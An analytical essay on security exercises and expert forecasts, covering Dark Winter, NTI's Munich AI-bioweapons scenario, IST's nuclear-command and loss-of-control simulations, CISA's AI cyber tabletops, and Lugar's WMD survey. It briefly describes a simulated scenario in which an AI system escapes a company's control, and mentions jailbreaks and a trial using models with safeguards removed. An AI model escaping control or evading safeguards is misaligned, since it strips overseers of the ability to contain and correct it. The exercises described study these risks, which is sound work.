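An average from one country may also be a poor guide to another. According to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972*, the exercise took most of its assumptions about the disease from a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. That outbreak mainly affected marginalised Kosovan Albanians, and it was hard to control partly because they had little public health provision. If so, the measured rate partly reflected that lack of provision, and the designers needed a reason to expect the same rate in Oklahoma City.

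The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's current web page, *Dark Winter*, describes the modelling inputs as fictional, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that they came from existing information. Calling the inputs fictional would be a good defence if the organisers had drawn only lessons that hold when the inputs change. They could have checked this by running the second and third meetings at both rates, or at least told the players that specialists disagreed.

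### What the exercise did to vaccine policy

Dark Winter may not have led to the large US vaccine stockpile that followed. The CDC already had a contract for 40 million doses when the players met, with the first deliveries due in 2004, so the exercise cannot have caused that order. By March 2002 the company Acambis had a contract to produce 209 million doses, but the anthrax attacks of October 2001 had come in between and would have been a strong reason to buy vaccine even without an exercise. CIDRAP News mentions the Acambis contract in its article on Dark Winter but does not link the two.

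The exercise may still have helped. Its participants went on to testify to Congress, and it was partly meant to persuade. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes it as a teaching tool used by biodefence advocates, who had to convince officials to take seriously a kind of attack that had never happened. The evidence supports the claim that Dark Winter made it easier to argue for a large stockpile, but not that it produced one.

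The larger order was not necessarily a mistake, either. Meltzer and colleagues thought that 40 million doses should be adequate, but they assumed an attack that infected 100 people, whereas Dark Winter assumed 3,000. In their model, ten times as many initial infections lead to ten times as many cases. At that proportion, 3,000 initial infections would lead to about 126,000 cases, and at the historical median of 2,155 doses per case the country would need some 270 million doses, even at a transmission rate of three. That median probably overstates the need, because it comes from small outbreaks, some of which set off huge campaigns (Yugoslavia vaccinated 18 million people over 175 cases). Still, someone who corrected the transmission rate but kept the 3,000 initial infections could end up recommending much the same stockpile.

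### The Munich exercise

NTI's exercise was the fifth it had run with the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 participants, including former US officials, a German military microbiologist, Chinese specialists in AI policy, and the chair of a vaccine foundation. Nobody on the list worked for a leading AI developer. Two came from Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA.

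The story had three stages. In July 2026, an unusual virus appears in an invented country and spreads to 12 others, and scientists see signs of engineering. A month later, there are more than 360,000 cases, and investigators identify the attackers as an extremist group with apocalyptic aims. A year after that, with 857 million cases and 60 million deaths, the first vaccine is reaching the public. The participants then played members of an international commission and had to recommend ways to prevent another attack. Participants in RAND's "Day After" exercises also finish by considering what should have been done earlier.

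AI plays a narrower part in the scenario than the headline suggests. The attackers used biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design parts of living systems. They did not need a chatbot to teach them biology, because the group was rich and already included trained microbiologists and virologists. Investigators in the scenario confirm that the tools contributed, but there is no information about how far the group would have got without them, so participants could not judge how much AI had helped. Participants discussed chatbots and automated laboratories as further dangers, and some argued that obtaining materials and learning practical skills would remain serious obstacles.

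The organisers' model assumes that each patient infects 2.4 others at first and 40% fewer once people take precautions. It also assumes that vaccination starts only on day 400, even though AI sped up work on the vaccine in the scenario. The death toll depends heavily on that date. Severance and colleagues deserve credit for printing the equations and every assumption, so that a critic can rerun the model with vaccination starting on day 200.

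The 14 participants reached six findings, and none favored a wait-and-see approach. They judged the scenario plausible and thought that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and potentially worse. They thought existing security arrangements were not ready, though governments could intervene at several points. They also concluded that developers of biological AI tools could lead on safeguards, that countries needed an official forum for discussing the risks, and that any controls should preserve the benefits to science.

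They also rated six kinds of measures on effectiveness, feasibility and burden on research. This comes closer to policy red-teaming than anything reported from the Homeland Security consultation or Wilton Park, because people had to find fault with specific proposals.

| Measure | What participants thought |
|---|---|
| Managed access: users prove who they are and why they need a powerful tool | Most promising; moderately to highly effective, and feasible |
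| Incentives, such as research grants that depend on good practice | Supported, mainly at national level |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness, but the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to adopt; some feared "security theater" |
| Punishment of misuse | Sharply divided; perhaps workable within countries |
| Controls on the data used to train the tools | Least support; hard to do and possibly harmful to science |

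Two of these ratings look weak against the exercise's own documents. The attackers in the scenario had real scientists and posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy what they needed, so a managed-access scheme that checks affiliations and credentials might well have let them in. Managed access was the participants' favourite measure, and the published account does not record anyone raising this problem.

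The participants may also have rejected the data controls for the wrong reason. They objected that huge amounts of biological data are already public, but the written option covered only data that is still private or not yet produced. Severance and colleagues note that participants discussed such data little. The objection would be a good one against the broader 2024 Homeland Security proposal, but it largely doesn't apply to this option. A facilitator could have caught the mismatch by reading the option aloud.

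The four recommendations come from the NTI team, who say that these don't necessarily reflect the participants' views. They want national AI safety institutes with biological expertise, a global platform for sharing good practice, more use of AI in defence against disease, and funding for research on safeguards. For the platform, they suggest building support for a forum that NTI founded. This fits the participants' request for an international forum and their wariness of new formal regimes, but NTI is poorly placed to judge whether its own forum is the best candidate.

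### Arnold and Mauroni's complaint

April Arnold has worked on arms control for 15 years, and Al Mauroni has worked on US military defence against chemical and biological weapons for 40. In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), they argue that imagined attacks of this kind have taken over weapons policy. They say hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using chemical weapons in Ukraine and China's military is rethinking biological warfare.

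In their account, almost any scenario can seem plausible because attacks are rare and weapons programmes are secret. Technical advisers used to keep the discussion realistic, but the government has closed or shrunk many of the offices where they worked, including the Homeland Security office that consulted on AI. People from neighbouring fields have stepped in with untested scenarios. Officials then spread the same money over a longer list of possible weapons, which leaves less for defence against the ones that exist.

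Arnold and Mauroni concede that concerns about AI and biology "may be valid", but argue that they should not displace known threats until someone produces a proper threat assessment, or a method for making decisions that goes beyond showing that something could be done. They want analysts to stress-test the assumptions in every scenario and to use existing records. The University of Maryland keeps a database of attempts by non-state groups to use these weapons, but the US government stopped funding it in 2024. Arnold and Mauroni suggest that technology companies could pay for such work.

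Dark Winter supports Arnold and Mauroni's point about assumptions. Its designers took a transmission rate from the high end of the evidence, applied it over several generations of infection, and showed the result to people who could not check it. But Arnold and Mauroni offer much less evidence that hypothetical threats are taking resources from real ones. By their own account, the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been largely flat for 20 years, even though frightening scenarios were common throughout. They also describe the recent closures as downsizing, and the closures removed people who worked on new threats as well as old ones, so budget cuts explain much of the real damage they describe.

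### Preparing for an attack without precedent

A database of past attacks, the kind of evidence Arnold and Mauroni prefer, cannot include an attack that depends on a new technology. At Munich, participants recalled that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had both tried to develop biological weapons, and said such groups had failed mainly because they lacked expertise or because the authorities stopped them in time. If AI supplies some of the missing expertise, those failures become less reassuring. But if the main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, as some participants argued, the historical record is still a fairly good guide. The record can't show which is true, but experiments on what people can do with AI help might.

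Preparation also takes time. In 2001 the first new smallpox vaccine was three years away. If a government waits for a precedent before preparing, the attack that provides it will also cause casualties.

Even an unlikely attack can justify a good deal of spending if it would kill enough people. The expected number of deaths is the probability of an attack multiplied by the deaths it would cause. If an attack like the one in the Munich scenario had a one in 1,000 chance of happening in the next ten years, the expected toll would be 60,000. But that probability is invented, and at one in a million the expected toll would be 60. Anyone can justify almost any programme by imagining enough deaths, so the case for spending depends heavily on how well experts can forecast biological risk. Arnold and Mauroni are right to distrust a scenario that comes without a probability.

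Officials can partly avoid this problem by favouring measures that work under many assumptions. Spare hospital capacity, quick diagnosis and clear legal powers would help against smallpox whether each patient infects three people or ten, and also against an engineered virus or a natural epidemic. Arnold and Mauroni object to defence offices stretching the word "biothreat" to spend money on natural disease. Their complaint is fair, since Congress approved the budget for something else, but measures that work against both attacks and natural disease are useful to a government that doesn't know which will come first.

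Measures that are worthwhile only under one assumption need better evidence. One example is a plan to vaccinate a whole population, because its value depends so much on whether the assumed figure is three or ten. Another is managed access to biological design tools, which is worthwhile only if the tools significantly help attackers and the checks can detect a fake company. NTI could test the second condition cheaply by giving a few biologists a month to invent a start-up and apply for access.

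## Officials and technologists in one exercise

No leading AI developer took part in the Munich exercise, so it could not show how such companies would work with officials. In a real crisis, the companies would understand the technology but have little legal power to act for the public, and the officials who hold that power might not understand the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has run exercises that brought both groups together, and the most informative of them went badly.

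### AI in nuclear command

On 10 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) brought more than 60 people to Washington for a day to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that connect nuclear weapons to the people authorised to use them. According to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), participants responsible for those systems included the Pentagon's director for NC3 and the colonel who ran the Air Force headquarters division for it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir also sent people.

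The organisers wrote four fictional scenarios based on two uncertainties: how far states would build AI into nuclear command, and what rules they would agree on. The scenarios appear in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025).

| World | AI in nuclear command | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deeply embedded, but only people can order a launch | A declaration signed by every nuclear-armed state except North Korea and Israel |
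| AI Arms Race | Spreading fast, with systems that update target lists themselves | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Mostly limited to support work such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting, which are hard to verify |
| Asymmetric Instability | The US and China are cautious; Russia, Pakistan and North Korea are not | Weak, with no enforcement |

Groups then worked through 18 questions. The first nine were about the world itself, including its risks, the guardrails it needed, and the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 to bring it about. The next eight covered three uses of AI (detecting an attack, adjusting targets as new intelligence arrives, and helping commanders decide) and then what worried and excited participants most. The last was about what researchers should study next.

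The question about decisions before 2030 is the most useful for testing policy. If arms control veterans cannot describe a believable route to the AI Stability Zone, a government should hesitate to base its plans on that declaration.

Other parts of the design protected the scenarios from criticism. The organisers urged participants not to "fight the scenario", citing limits of time and classification. Most exercises need a rule like this, because an argument about whether North Korea would really behave that way can take all morning. But the scenario writers had already settled some questions that this mixed group was unusually well placed to answer. The arms-race world includes the sentence "Lawyers have figured out how to ensure target packages are adapted quickly." Officials could have addressed whether a commander may lawfully act on a list that software changed a minute ago, and engineers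 could have addressed whether anyone could check the list in that minute. In the AI Stability Zone, AI may not recommend targets but may help commanders refine their response options. A nuclear planner would probably want to know how software can refine a response option without recommending targets, since an option normally includes what to strike.

Fictional settings also let people talk without revealing secrets. The drawback is that officers could not explain how the real systems work, so engineers could not tell them where a particular model would fail. Homeland Security's consultation had run into the same problem.

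IST published the questions but not the groups' answers. The closest its account of the day comes to findings is a statement by its chief executive, Philip Reiner, about what "this work" had revealed. He said that military purchasing can't keep up with innovation, and that the people who operate nuclear command systems are reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrust the tools and doubt the quality of the data. He still expected AI to "seep into" many parts of nuclear command, including warning and planning. Reiner was describing IST's wider project as well as the workshop, so it is unclear how much of this came from the 60 participants.

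The operators' reluctance, which he called a "disconnect", may be good judgement, because an operator who doubts the data has a sound reason to keep a tool out until somebody has tested it. His other prediction is more worrying, because AI could affect nuclear decisions through neighbouring systems that the operators don't control. Rebecca Hersman, who spoke at the dinner before the workshop, later warned of "AI creep" in monitoring and decision-support systems on the boundary between conventional and nuclear forces. If she is right, a rule that covers only nuclear command will miss much of the problem.

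IST followed the workshop with working groups that include chief executives of technology companies and a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces.

### A simulated loss of control

Two days before the nuclear workshop, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran a crisis simulation alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, which begins with ambiguous intelligence suggesting that a leading AI company may have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference follow, then weaknesses in infrastructure, then the possibility that China has achieved AGI. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, how to contain the system, and what the law allowed.

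One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. He may be right that no plan exists, but playing the CIA in an exercise doesn't give participants access to the CIA's plans, so someone would have to ask the agencies. A plan can also be useful without covering everything. For example, a list of who may order a company to disconnect a system, and under which statute, would help in most versions of the scenario.

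IST concluded that current ways of responding to crises "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. The tentative wording is appropriate after one simulation in which the players had no real powers.

### The exercise that went badly

In July 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran another exercise in the Rocky Mountains, with leaders from AI companies, former senior government officials and leaders of civil society groups. Reiner describes it in his letter to supporters in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). As his team added complications and gave AI tools a larger part in the decisions, the participants became confused, "but not in the intended ways". The people from industry expected the former officials to understand the tools and use them to act decisively. The former officials replied that industry had the experts and that the tools were untrustworthy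 and unfamiliar.

Reiner did not name the exercise or its sponsor, or describe the scenario, so outsiders can't tell which decision the participants were stuck on. His account is still fairly credible, because IST exists to connect technologists with policymakers and he was telling its funders that the connection had seemed to be "crumbling".

Many of RAND's players had wanted help from AI companies during a crisis. In the Rockies, the companies took part and the group still got stuck, so access to experts is not enough. If an AI tool advises shutting down part of the power grid to stop an attack, an engineer from the company can say how often the tool was wrong in tests. But she can't order the shutdown, and she doesn't know what error rate would be acceptable for a decision that cuts power to hospitals. An official with the authority to give the order can't judge the advice and may not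 know to ask about the error rate in tests. Each can reasonably wait for the other to act.

This problem is easier to solve before a crisis. Officials and engineers could agree in advance on which tools the government may rely on, what evidence of reliability it needs for each kind of decision, and who makes the final call. Engineers would then have a standard to report against, and officials would have a reason to act or refuse to act.

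A simpler possible explanation is that the former officials had never used these tools before. Few people would base a national decision on software they first saw that morning, and reasonably so. If so, a few days of training might have helped more than any new agreement about authority. The two explanations call for different spending, and IST could test which is right by training one group on the tools beforehand and giving another group only an agreed division of responsibilities.

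The group that Reiner describes also included nobody with current authority. A former official knows how a department works but can no longer commit it to anything or call on its lawyers and technical staff. Serving officials might have been more decisive, or more cautious because their mistakes would have consequences.

Participants still valued the day. Reiner quotes a leader from an AI company who told him that it "had a profound influence on the direction of our research", but doesn't say how the research changed. A former Defense Department official said that ordinary military wargames could not have produced such insights because companies are rarely present. Reiner concluded that technology had outpaced the existing playbooks and that IST should help write new ones. The exercise supports the first claim better than the second, because it exposed a problem but didn't test any playbook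 as a solution.

### From exercise to playbook at CISA

In June 2024, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The exercise simulated a cyberattack on an organisation that uses AI and did not involve weapons of mass destruction. CISA said it would support a playbook for handling AI security incidents, which the agency planned to publish by the end of the year. Foreign government offices also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

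In the scenario, hackers get past a customised AI agent that defends an organisation's email system. According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024), the organisers kept some of the government participants out until the third part. By then the companies had been dealing with the incident for some time and had to explain it to officials who knew nothing about it. This is a neat way to test the problem that appeared in the Rockies a year later, because it makes the transfer of knowledge part of the exercise. CISA's public statements leave out what the officials misunderstood and how long the briefing took, which would be valuable to know.

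CISA then held a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, which supplies data and AI systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercise added organisations that were building AI into critical infrastructure and used a draft of the playbook. Because CISA could still change the text, this exercise was closer to policy red-teaming than any of IST's. The plan appears to have changed, since Washington Technology had reported that the second exercise would test the playbook after its release. Testing a draft is better because an agency is more willing to fix a mistake it has not yet published.

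The playbook that CISA released differs visibly in a few ways from the one it announced in June 2024. The title changed from "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook". A Cisco engineer whom CISA quoted at the launch still used the old name, so the change may have come late. The early description emphasised coordinating the response to an incident. At the launch, CISA emphasised voluntary sharing of information about both incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and the playbook's explanation of what the agency might do with that information.

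The new title may imply a narrower scope. A chatbot that works as designed and helps a criminal might count as a security incident, but "cybersecurity" suggests that somebody has broken into or tampered with a system. The title could equally be a tidier label for the same content. CISA credited about 150 specialists with shaping the playbook through the two exercises, but it did not link any particular change to a specialist's objection, so it is unclear how much the second exercise achieved.

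In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the first exercise, Lucas praised the event but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem. Lucas thought it more useful to ask what each organisation lacked and why another might hesitate to supply it. Participants can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, as well as government agencies such as the Justice Department and the Defense Department, which have different missions, powers and data. A company that has just found a flaw in its model might want to warn the businesses that use it without telling its rivals, and it might speak less freely with prosecutors in the room. Lucas found it hard to define one protocol that would suit everyone and suggested much more specific rules for who receives what.

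The playbook deals with part of this by explaining what CISA may do with a report, which gives companies one less reason to stay silent. But sharing is voluntary, so a company can still decide not to report a breach if it expects to lose customers by doing so. The exercise could show officials and companies how to cooperate once they wanted to, but it is a poor test of whether they would want to, because participants have almost nothing at stake in a four-hour drill.

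Lucas also wondered whether AI incidents differ enough from other cyber incidents to need their own arrangements, and suspected that existing ones could adapt. CISA could have tested that by running the same attack against an email system without AI and noting where the response differed.

### Possible suppliers at the Pentagon

Critics of Gladstone's action plan worried mostly about its authors' opinions, but participants in an exercise may also profit from its result. On 27 April 2026, the Army invited 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. They came from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. In the scenario, set during a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an enemy uses AI to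 attack Army networks faster than human defenders can respond.

The Army asked participants to identify existing AI tools that could give its defenders an advantage, and planned to begin trials of promising ones within 30 to 90 days. Several participants worked for companies that could sell such tools. An earlier exercise in September 2025, with about 15 chief executives, had already led to an Army programme to bring AI into combat units, budgeting and supply chains.

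Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said he took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, none of which was a specific product. That is some reassurance that executives did not use the day to pitch their own software, but the account comes from the Army's public affairs office, and its article does not list the 19 items. A company can also benefit without anyone naming its product. If the general leaves convinced that AI agents should handle the first response to every attack, all the companies that sell such agents gain a larger market.

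Competition between the companies only partly protects against biased advice. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell rival products, so each has a good reason to point out the other's exaggerations. But neither has much reason to suggest that the Army spend the money on replacing old equipment or training more people instead. The Army made this gap worse by asking which AI tools would help without asking whether AI was the best remedy.

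The exercise also covered policies that might slow the adoption of AI across the Army. Some may be outdated purchasing rules, and others may be safety tests that take time for good reasons. Suppliers would gain if the Army dropped either kind, so it needs someone without a sales interest to tell them apart. Its own cyber specialists could do this, and several of their organisations helped run the exercise.

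Companies had different interests in CISA's exercises. Some, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, sell protection for AI systems, and CISA's press releases quoted their executives warning about threats to those systems. The warnings may be accurate, but they also help promote the companies' products. Other participants build AI models and would have to do the reporting, so they gain if reporting stays voluntary. CISA states in its standard disclaimer that it does not endorse any company, which addresses favouritism between companies but not an interest they all share.

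Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, paid for the nuclear workshop, but the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Meta among its supporters for 2025. Scale AI's head of growth for defence gave formal remarks at the dinner before the workshop. She may know a great deal about what the military needs, but her work also depends on the military buying more AI.

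Excluding companies would defeat the purpose of these exercises by removing the people who know how the systems fail. An organiser can instead have them explain what a tool does and answer questions, then ask them to leave before officials decide whether the government needs it. The Army could also publish the 19 items alongside a list of the companies that won its trials. If the winners closely matched the 14 companies in the exercise, that would show where to investigate, though it would not prove improper influence, since the biggest suppliers were likely to win some of that work anyway.

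## How accurate weapons experts' forecasts have been

Most of these exercises depended on participants' judgments of what was likely, but few produced probabilities that anyone could check later. Callahan gave no probability for her forecast about laboratory work, and the Munich participants only called their scenario plausible. A few studies have asked experts on weapons and biology to record probabilities, so some of their answers can be compared with what happened.

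Calibration is the usual standard for judging forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but someone who forecasts biological attacks may wait her whole career for one result, so she has little chance to learn that her 10% should have been 1%.

### Senator Lugar's survey

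In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. He published the 85 replies in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). The respondents included former weapons inspectors, a former defence secretary, a former director of the CIA and Sam Nunn, who had played the president in Dark Winter. They could skip any question, and Lugar listed their names without linking them to specific answers.

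| Attack | Next five years: median | Average | Next ten years: median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The nuclear question covered an attack by anyone, anywhere in the world, while the other three covered only attacks by terrorists. To count, a biological or chemical attack had to be "major" and cause "numerous fatalities", and a dirty bomb had to affect a major portion of a city. Most of the averages are well above the medians because some respondents gave very high numbers.

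The survey's best-known figure is a 70% chance of some WMD attack within ten years, but respondents were not asked to estimate this. Lugar wrote that their answers suggested a combined risk of "as much as 70%" over ten years and up to 50% over five, but he did not explain how he calculated either figure. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-analysed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and could not find a combination of averages or medians that produced either one.

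One simple calculation comes close. If the four risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be one minus the chance of avoiding all four. With the ten-year medians, that is

1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 0.67

and the five-year medians give 48%. (The averages give 80% and 61%.) But Lugar explicitly rejected this method, because the risks are not independent. A group that can get hold of nuclear material, for example, is also better placed to make a dirty bomb. However he reached it, the 70% was the senator's own reading of the answers and not a forecast that 85 experts had made.

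### What happened next

Booker and colleagues say that none of the attacks in the survey has occurred since 2005, and they rate the experts' predictions as poor. That rating depends on how the survey questions were worded. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The US and its allies blamed the Syrian government, so the attack does not count under a question about terrorists. But it was certainly a WMD attack in the ordinary sense, and anyone who remembers only the headline figure of 70% could fairly say that the forecast came true. Insurgents in Iraq also added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007. The explosives seem to have caused most of the deaths, so anyone scoring the survey would have to decide whether these were "major" chemical attacks.

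Suppose the ten years after Lugar's 2005 forecast passed without an attack. He put the combined risk at 70%, which left a 30% chance of a quiet decade, so one quiet decade can't refute his forecast. It can still favour one forecaster over another. A sceptic who had put the combined risk at 10% would have given a quiet decade a 90% chance, three times as much as Lugar did. Someone who trusted the two equally in 2005 should therefore have trusted the sceptic three times as much by 2015. This is real but not overwhelming evidence that 70% was too high.

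Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question put the risk at 100%, and they were wrong. A single decade without the event cannot refute any forecast below 100%.

Booker and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their verdict suggests. In one calculation, they assume that the experts' average five-year estimates held for three consecutive five-year periods. The chance of seeing no attack of a given type would then be between 44% and 61%, which they compare to flipping a coin. But an outcome that had about even odds under a forecast doesn't discredit the forecast. Pooling the four attack types makes the evidence stronger, because the same method then gives about an 8% chance of 15 years without any attack. However, this assumes that the risks are independent and constant, and the experts had said neither.

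The survey's question about new nuclear states is a better test, because the answer is a count and most respondents gave similar forecasts. Of the 77 people who forecast the next ten years, 60 expected two to five more countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and only eight expected fewer than two. Lugar described these answers as showing "substantial agreement", but North Korea, which carried out its first test in October 2006, is the only new nuclear state known to have been added by 2015, so most of the forecasts were too high. Over 20 years, the average forecast was 7.5 new nuclear states, and only three of 63 respondents expected fewer than two. By 2025, no other country was known to have followed North Korea.

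Warnings like the respondents' may have led governments to work harder at prevention, as Lugar wanted, and the respondents could cite this in defense of their forecasts. But they were asked to forecast what would happen given whatever governments did, so a good forecaster should already have allowed for those efforts.

### Who was asked, and how the answers spread

The choice of respondents probably raised the estimates. Lugar wrote to people whose opinions he valued, and he had co-written the law that created the main US programme for securing Soviet weapons. More than a quarter of the respondents named that programme or one of its aims as the world's top priority. Of the 84 who answered a question on spending, 66 said their country spent too little on non-proliferation and nobody said it spent too much. However, Lugar recruited from both the right and the left, and he warned readers that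 the survey was not a scientific poll.

Self-interest may also explain the high estimates. In an appendix to the re-analysis, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. The profession as a whole does have that incentive, but it is a less convincing explanation for these particular answers, since nobody outside the survey team would know which expert had given a high number. The availability heuristic is at least as likely an explanation.

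Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited Lugar's survey between 2005 and mid-2023, and most took the numbers at face value despite his warning. One of the earliest, from the Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, had the headline "Next Decade Holds a 70 Percent Chance of a Nuclear Terrorist Act". The 70% was Lugar's own estimate for four kinds of attack, but Bellona presented it as the experts' forecast for nuclear terrorism alone. The experts' average for a nuclear attack was 29.2%, even with attacks by governments included. Another writer reported that figure as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question had asked about the whole world. People could easily misreport a workshop's numbers in the same way.

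### How far the experts disagree

The respondents also disagreed widely about attacks, which an average doesn't show. Three people put the chance of a chemical attack within ten years at zero, and three put it at 100%. Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from the survey's charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast together explained only 8% of the variation. Differences between the respondents are the most likely explanation for the rest. A workshop with eight of these experts could therefore get a very different answer from a workshop with another eight.

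The disagreement is large enough to change policy. About 62% of respondents put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%. Edieal Pinker, who has written about terror warnings, pointed out that the top of that range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras looked at a sample of analysts' estimates from outside the survey, covering the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and found that they also "differ widely".

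Some of the answers may not have been estimates at all. An unusually large number fell between 50% and 59%, about three times as many as in the ranges on either side, and Booker and colleagues suspect that many respondents simply wrote 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. The median for a chemical attack was also 15% over both five years and ten, which would make the second five years free of risk. (Slightly different people answered the two questions, so this may not be any one person's mistake.)

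Booker and colleagues think the survey should have asked for ranges and reasons. Reasons would help a great deal, since a reader could see whether two experts disagreed about terrorists' intentions or about how hard a weapon is to build. To show the benefit of ranges, Booker and colleagues count every answer below 20% as a range from zero to 19%, which raises the share of "correct" five-year nuclear forecasts from 5% to 68%. But a range from zero to 100% would have been right every time, so ranges help only if the scoring penalises wide ones.

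A Delphi study is a more structured way to deal with disagreement. Experts answer separately, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually without knowing who said what. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, took up the question of biological weapons for a practical reason: a government that wants to know whether legitimate research creates a security risk must first judge how likely anyone is to use such weapons. They called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". If the answers move closer together between rounds, the experts may have learned from one another's reasons, or they may have drifted towards the middle to avoid standing out. If the answers stay apart, the organiser has at least avoided presenting an average as a consensus. Neither outcome shows who is right. (Group pressure on judgement has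 its own history, in Team B and the experiments on appointed critics.)

### Forecasts about AI and epidemics

Lugar's respondents answered before chatbots were a concern. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* dealt directly with AI and defined its events much more carefully. In that study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Both groups then said how their estimates would change if large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability.

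| What the experts were to assume | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The institute had found some of the experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already take the danger seriously.

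Two of these forecasts are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus would be far more alarming than a good score on a test, yet the median expert thought it would raise the risk slightly less (1.25% versus 1.5%). With only 46 people, that difference may be noise, but experts with a consistent view of the risk should have forecast a much higher figure for the live-virus scenario. The answers look more like a general sense that AI would multiply the risk by about four or five.

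Policymakers would most like to use the estimated benefit of safeguards. By the experts' estimates, the assumed AI ability adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk and the safeguards remove 0.85, nearly 90% of the increase. The safeguards include protection against jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar products to check customers and orders. The experts had to assume that these measures were in place, and the contribution of each one can't be separated out from their combined figure. The figure also doesn't cover the problems that a policy red team would look for, such as a supplier in a country without the law. It reflects an informed opinion that the measures are worth having, but nobody has measured their effect.

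The experts were badly wrong about timing. Most expected AI to gain the abilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test in April 2025, within months of when the forecasts were made. The institute thought AI had probably reached another of the listed abilities as well. A government that planned around the median forecast would have expected about five more years to prepare.

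Waiting will not show whether the main estimates were accurate. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so a year without one would barely help distinguish between the two. The forecast about the test was a more useful check because the result came soon, and it showed that the forecast was badly wrong.

### A trial with 153 novices

In August 2025 the non-profit Active Site told the institute about an experiment that could test a different belief, that AI would help beginners do practical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the experiment's design and what forecasters had expected.

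The 153 participants were novices who spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. They had the materials they needed but minimal instructions. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks.

Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is not evidence that AI made people perform worse.

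Before the results came out, 77 forecasters had predicted them. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
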